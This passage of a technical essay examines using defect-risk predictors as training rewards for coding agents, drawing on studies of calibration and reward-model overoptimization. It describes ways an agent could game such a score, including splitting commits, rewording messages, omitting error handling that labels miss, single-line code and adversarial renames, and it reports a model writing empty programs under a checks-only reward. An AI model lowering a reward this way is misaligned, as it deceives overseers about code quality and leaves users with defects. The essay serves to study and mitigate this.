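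A team could test the condition directly by randomly assigning tasks to two versions of the agent, merging the results, waiting for the labels, and comparing the defect rates of commits with similar scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between defect rates of 10% and 13% within one range of scores, it would need about 1,800 commits from each version. The team could also check, across many past versions of the agent, whether those with lower average scores introduced fewer defects. *Many Hands Make Light Work* cautions that this kind of analysis typically needs many past experiments.

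The tasks that Patel and colleagues collected allow a faster but narrower check. Researchers could calculate risk scores for the eleven models' patches and see whether patches with the same score fail the later tests equally often, whichever model wrote them. They would not have to wait for labels, because users found these defects months or years ago. However, the tests would miss any new defects that the models introduced.

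### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Experiments with other learned rewards suggest what a risk score would need. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models called verifiers to judge whether a coding agent had solved its task. A verifier reads the full record of the agent's work, and the system compares the probabilities the verifier assigns to "YES" and "NO". Meta's Diff Risk Score works similarly.

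Two of these verifiers were almost equally good at choosing among an agent's attempts, raising its success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with the first, but training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed. Shum and colleagues found that the first verifier had a higher AUC (0.764 versus 0.669) and a lower calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates (0.077 versus 0.210).

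Selection depends only on which attempt has the lowest risk score, but reinforcement learning uses every score. In the earlier example, four attempts had risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. If a predictor instead gave them 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.90, the same attempt would be selected. But in GRPO the advantages would be 0.61, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, so training would hardly distinguish the best attempt from the third-best.

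The final reward combined tests with the verifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1. A solved task earned 1 plus the score, an unsolved one earned the score alone, and an unfinished attempt earned the score minus 0.5. The verifier could therefore rank attempts within each group, but it could not lift a failed attempt above a successful one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, the combined reward led to a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The researchers also tried the trained agents on other benchmarks:

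| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and verifier | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Verifier only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The poorly calibrated verifier also had a lower AUC, so these results do not show how much of the damage came from calibration alone. But they do show that a score can work well for selection and still be unsuitable as a reward. This is a serious concern for JIT predictors, because researchers usually compare them by ranking and often train them on resampled data, which harms calibration.

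SWE-RM had two advantages over a defect predictor. Its labels came from tests, so they were available right after each attempt, and its training data came from coding agents rather than people. Because labels were so easy to get, the researchers could train on 100,000 examples, which reduced the calibration error to 0.067, from 0.481 with 500. Labels for a defect predictor trained on agent commits would take months to arrive, and a single project might supply only a few thousand. SWE-RM predicts whether code passes the tests, whereas a defect predictor is most useful for the errors that tests miss.

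### Rewards for secure code and clean static checks

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that is closer to predicted risk. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion weights to detect vulnerabilities, using code from before and after real security fixes. During reinforcement learning, this model checks each new program for the one type of weakness that the researchers designed the task to provoke. The reward is 2 if the model classifies the code as safe and 0 otherwise.

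An empty program would always be safe, so the reward also compares each program with what the original model wrote for the same task. A program between 30% shorter and 50% longer earns 1 point, one that is 30% to 50% shorter loses half a point, and one that is more than 50% shorter or longer loses 2 points. Another term rewards code structure similar to the original's. In the holiday example, if A were the reference, B would lose 2 points for being 90% shorter.

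The trained models produced safe code 11% to 16% more often. A combined measure of safety and working code rose by about 10%, while earlier training methods had lowered it by 14% to 54%. The models improved although the detector had an average precision of only 59% on four test sets, so a reward can be useful even if many of the detector's warnings are wrong.

The detector examines what the code does instead of the author's record or the file's history, which most defect predictors use. It also looks for one known type of weakness at a time, while a JIT score has to cover every kind of defect, including wrong due dates. The detector labels code safe or unsafe instead of giving a probability, so it provides no evidence about rewards that depend on small differences in risk.

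Static checkers use fixed rules to look for problems in code without running it. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared rewards from Pylint, a static checker for Python, with rewards from running tests. They trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly refining all of it instead of adding one word at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that one of them, DiffuCoder, solved in all three attempts.

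| Reward in training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Static checks | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Code in the right format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |

Static checks did best on all three benchmarks, but only the gain on HumanEval was large. A reward for putting the code in the right format achieved most of that gain without checking the code for faults. Tests did worse partly because the models failed most of the harder tasks, so nearly every attempt earned the same reward of zero. The results for the second model, Dream-Coder, were more mixed.

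These benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems, and the study measured whether solutions passed tests, not whether defects appeared later. Still, some of Pylint's rules have an advantage over a learned risk score. Using an undefined variable is a mistake whether a person or an agent does it, so that warning should remain valid as the policy changes. A large number of added lines only suggests risk, and how strongly it does so depends on who wrote them and why.

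## How optimizing the score can stop reducing defects

A coding agent can lower its risk score by writing code with fewer defects or by changing only what the predictor measures, such as commit size. In the invented line-counting model, splitting a 400-line commit into four equal commits lowers the score per commit by 72%, from 0.269 to 0.076, although users receive the same code.

### Splitting one commit into four

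Suppose the four scores are correct and the commits are independent, so that a defect in one does not make a defect in another more likely. The chance that at least one of them introduces a defect is

1 − 0.924⁴ = 0.271

The task as a whole is therefore about as risky as before. Whether the agent gains anything by splitting depends on the unit that the reward applies to, which can be a commit or a whole task. The table shows what the model gives for the same 400 lines:

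| Commits | Lines in each | Average score | Chance of at least one defect | Score of the combined patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.119 | 0.224 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.076 | 0.271 | 0.269 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.269 |

A reward based on the average score keeps improving as the agent splits the same work into more commits. The chance of at least one defect is a better basis, but it also depends on how the work is split. It is lowest for two commits and very high for forty, because the model gives even an empty commit a score of 0.047. Of the three, only the score of the combined patch stays the same regardless of the split.

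Splitting commits might still reduce defects if people review them, since a small change is easier to check than a large one. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research that found reviewers perform better on small changes. It also reports an experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed changes to a small Java game. The researchers had planted three defects. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, while the other half received two, one with a refactoring and one with a new feature.

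The participants with two pull requests found 17 defects in total, and those with one found 20. Chance could easily explain this difference, but with only 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Splitting reduced false alarms from six to one, which was statistically significant. Reviews took about 14 minutes with one pull request and 13 with two.

The researchers had also split the change by purpose, which an agent that splits commits to lower its score has no reason to do. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes a trade-off in the size of pull requests. A large one can contain more than a reviewer can inspect with equal care, but a fragmented one may lack the context needed to judge it. Better review could justify some splitting, but not the 72% drop in the score, which the agent gets even if nobody reviews the commits.

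### Three reasons why the score and the defects diverge

One reason is that a feature can accompany defects without causing them. Kamei and colleagues found that commits that fixed a bug were riskier in open-source projects, but the word "fix" in the message did not make them riskier. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to z, the sum before conversion to a probability, whenever the commit message contains "fix". A 40-line commit with the message "Fix due dates" then gets a score of 0.091. If the agent writes "Update due dates" instead, the score is 0.057, although the code is identical. Commit size is partly this kind of feature, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks.

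Optimizing the score can also stop reducing defects because of systematic label errors. Suppose the invoice program downloads a list of public holidays from an outside service. A careful patch includes 20 lines to handle the case where the service does not respond. An agent leaves them out, which makes the patch shorter and does not affect the tests. Months later the service fails, the program crashes, and a developer adds the missing lines. Because this fix doesn't delete or modify any existing lines, SZZ has no line to trace, and the agent's commit remains labeled clean.

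In *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly. They generated 279 small artificial project histories, each with one or more known defect-inducing commits, and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. Seventeen of the histories contained defects caused by missing or deleted code, and no configuration gave a fully correct answer for any of them. In 14 of the 17, the fix only added code, and no configuration returned any commit. Because the histories are artificial, they cannot show how common such defects are in real projects.

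More detailed tracing can widen the gap. One configuration that traced individual words and symbols handled more of the 279 histories correctly than the same method applied to whole lines. But when a fix changed `return locked;` to `return !locked;`, it had nothing to trace because the fix only added a symbol.

A predictor trained on such labels can rate the careless patch as safer than the careful one, just as mislabeling reversed the ranking of refactorings and logic changes in the earlier example.

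The score can also fail on commits unlike any in the training data, even if the relationship it relies on was real in that data. People seldom write lines longer than about 120 characters, so the number of added lines is a fair measure of how much they have written. But an agent could put a whole function on a single line of 3,000 characters, and the line-counting model would give that commit a score of 0.048, the same as a one-word correction.

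Agents' commits already differ from people's before anyone trains an agent on a risk score. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, 1.32 times the rate for human commits in the same projects. A predictor that treats bug fixes as risky would score Claude Code's commits as risky more often. But developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, so the higher scores might not reflect a higher risk. Another agent, OpenHands, added more than 100 lines in 34% of its 41 commits, compared with 24% of 58 human commits, though samples this small could differ by chance.

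### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Researchers have to measure both the proxy reward and the true outcome as a policy changes to find out how much optimization is too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) for reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as the true outcome.

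The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward throughout. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. A team that saw only the proxy reward would not have known that the gold reward had started to fall.

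Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new policy has moved from the starting one:

KL = average of ln(new probability of an output / its starting probability)

The average is over the new policy's outputs. If training rules out half of the outputs and doubles the probability of each of the rest, the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of four attempts and 3.17 for the best of 64.

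With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here *a* describes how much optimization helps at first, and *b* describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. Gao and colleagues estimated both numbers separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

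For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is a − 2bd, so the reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 attempts.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4. The table shows both curves with these values:

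| d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | −3.00 | 0.62 |
| 8 | −8.00 | −0.32 |

A negative gain means the policy is worse than it was before optimization. The two columns don't show which method is better, because they use different invented values of b. In the experiments, reinforcement learning peaked at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n did.

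Random errors in the proxy would not produce such a fall by themselves. If true quality and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real, and the true gain keeps growing. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their proxies also had an advantage over a defect predictor, because every training label agreed with the gold model. Systematic label errors, like those for missing error handling, would add to the effects they measured.

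### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found that more training data improved the results, but they had no clear formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the highest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. While K is the smaller of the two, the gain can grow in proportion to d, as it does at the start of the best-of-n curve. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization cannot raise the limit and may make the policy worse.

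More data raises the limit slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the limit by only 41%. The formula also suggests that a team with a thousand times as much data should allow only about twice the KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues proved the limit for a simplified model and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. About a third of the prompts were coding tasks. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain, plain ln M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80.3%. The first two fit almost equally well, so these results do not settle the exact formula. The pattern held when random errors reversed about a third of the labels. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they did not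 use human judgments.

Nobody appears to have measured such curves for a defect predictor, so the values of a and b are unknown, and the formulas may not apply. Researchers could make a first measurement without training an agent. They could take the tasks that Patel and colleagues collected, have an agent write 64 patches for each, and choose the patch with the lowest risk score among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. The tests from the later fixes would serve as the gold reward. If the chosen patches failed more of these tests at 64 than at 16, the peak would lie below 64.

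### Rewarding code quality alone

A model can learn to score well without doing its task when the reward leaves out part of that task. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents REAL, a training method that uses automatic checks for security flaws and for problems that make code hard to maintain, such as missing type annotations. In early experiments, the researchers rewarded the model only for passing these checks, and it learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

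REAL therefore combines the checks with the share of unit tests passed and subtracts a point for code that does not run. The table compares the rewards on 519 programming problems, using models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. It gives the percentage of problems where the code passed all the tests and the percentage where it passed the checks.

| Reward in training | Tests, 0.5B | Checks, 0.5B | Tests, 7B | Checks, 7B |
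|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Checks only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

When rewarded only for passing checks, the small model almost always passed them but lost more than three-quarters of its ability to solve the problems. The larger model lost very little, so a one-sided reward does not always do this much damage. When the larger model was rewarded only for passing tests, the share of its programs that were safe from a common attack fell from 88% to 6% on a set of database tasks.

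The combined reward did well on both measures, but the reward and the final score came from the same checks. The 92.3% would include any code that passed the checks without being easier to maintain. An independent measure, such as the number of later repairs, could have shown whether this happened.

### Edits that change a prediction but not the program

An agent can also lower its score with edits that don't change what the program does, if those edits affect the predictor's output. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) demonstrated this weakness in a model that suggests names for functions. For a function that sorts a list, the model correctly suggested "sort" with a probability of 98.5%. Renaming one variable from `array` to `ttypes` changed the suggestion to "contains", with a probability of almost 100%. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`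 changed it to "escape".

Across the models and tasks tested, such edits changed a correct prediction to a wrong one up to 94% of the time. Some defenses greatly reduced this rate while lowering accuracy on unedited code by only about 2%. The method needs access to the model's internals to calculate which new name would shift the prediction most. An agent in training doesn't have this access, but it gets a score for each of many thousands of attempts, so it could learn by trial and error which names improve its score.

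These experiments did not include defect predictors. Nam and colleagues found that the code-text predictors they tested relied on which words occurred in a change and hardly reacted when its meaning was reversed, which suggests that such predictors could be vulnerable too. A new variable name would not affect a predictor that uses only change metrics, but an agent can influence several of those metrics more easily.

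### Requiring tests and limiting optimization

A team can rule out empty programs and unfinished work by giving no reward to patches that fail any of the task's tests, provided the agent cannot edit the tests that decide its reward. This does not cover defects that the tests miss, and Patel and colleagues found that such defects are common. Among patches that pass, the patch without error handling still earns a higher reward. The team could add tests in which the holiday service fails, but the team can only test for failures it has thought of.

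Limiting optimization keeps the policy close to the region where the predictor is accurate. A team can choose the best of four patches instead of the best of 400, stop training early, or subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

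A limit helps only if the team knows roughly where the peak is, which it cannot learn from the risk score. Some harmful changes also require very little KL divergence. If the starting policy writes "fix" in half of its commit messages, learning never to write it takes a KL divergence of only 0.69, about as much as choosing the best of four attempts. Learning to always leave out error handling would take the same KL divergence if the agent already did so half of the time.

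### Scoring whole tasks

Basing the reward on the combined patch removes the benefit of splitting a task into smaller commits, but the team should then train the predictor on whole tasks too. It could group old commits by issue number and label a task defect-inducing if any of its commits induced a defect. The groups would contain some errors because some commits have a wrong issue number or none.

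An agent could still leave part of the work for a later task. It might add the holiday feature now and wait for a bug report before handling the missing response. The team would then have to attribute the repair to the original task, which requires the same tracing that SZZ often gets wrong. Scoring whole tasks also doesn't stop an agent from writing misleading commit messages or oversized lines.

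### Combining predictors and retraining

An ensemble is a group of predictors that score the same patch. A cautious team would use the highest risk score from the group. If three predictors give a patch 0.05, 0.06 and 0.30, the reward would use 0.30, so the agent could not benefit when only one or two of them underestimate the risk. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization, but one found that they did not eliminate it.

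Ensembles work best when their members make different errors. Predictors trained on the same SZZ labels would all learn that patches without error handling are safe, so even the highest of their scores for such a patch would be too low. It might help to combine a defect predictor with checks that do not learn from past labels, such as a rule that flags every request to an outside service without error handling.

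Retraining on the agent's own commits addresses the problem of unfamiliar code. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a team divides the optimization into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each:

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gain of 1.23, while four rounds give 4.00. The formula assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. Nobody has confirmed these assumptions over many rounds.

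In Gao and colleagues' setting, new labels are available as soon as someone compares the answers. A defect predictor with a 90-day waiting time would need at least 270 days for the three retrainings between four rounds. The new data would also include only patches the team merged, which mostly have low scores. To learn about the others, the team could merge a randomly chosen passing patch for a small share of tasks.

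Retraining cannot correct a systematic label error either, because the new labels come from the same procedure. If agents start omitting more error handling, SZZ will label most of those commits clean, and each new predictor will give such commits lower risk scores. Reverts, which Nam and colleagues used as labels, would also miss many of these defects, because developers usually repair missing error handling by adding it rather than reverting the whole commit.

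### Auditing against later defects

The only direct test is to count the defects that turn up later in a randomized comparison like the one described earlier. The team would train one version of the agent with the risk score and the other with tests alone, then merge code from both under the same review rules. It would have to keep both versions unchanged while collecting the tasks.

Suppose 20% of tasks lead to a defect with the ordinary agent and 16% with the other version. As in the earlier example of label delay, developers find half of the remaining defects every 90 days. The team merges 50 tasks per working day, split equally between the two, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

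| Waiting time after each merge | Defect rates found | Tasks needed per version | Days until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 270 |
| 180 days | 15% and 12% | 2,000 | 294 |
| 270 days | 17.5% and 14% | 1,700 | 365 |

A longer wait reveals more defects, so the team needs fewer tasks, but the result still arrives later. Even the fastest audit takes about nine months. If the team updates the agent every day, the audited version is about 270 updates old by then. Looking for a peak takes longer because the team has to compare at least three versions, from early, middle and late in training. With a 90-day wait, that would take about a year.

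The audit also needs labels that do not share the predictor's errors. If SZZ labels both the training data and the audit, an agent that leaves out error handling will appear to have improved on both the predictor's score and the audit. Developers could record which task caused each defect they fix, or a language model could trace a random sample of fixes, including those that only add code. When both agents work in the same project, the person or model tracing the defects should not know which agent wrote which commit.
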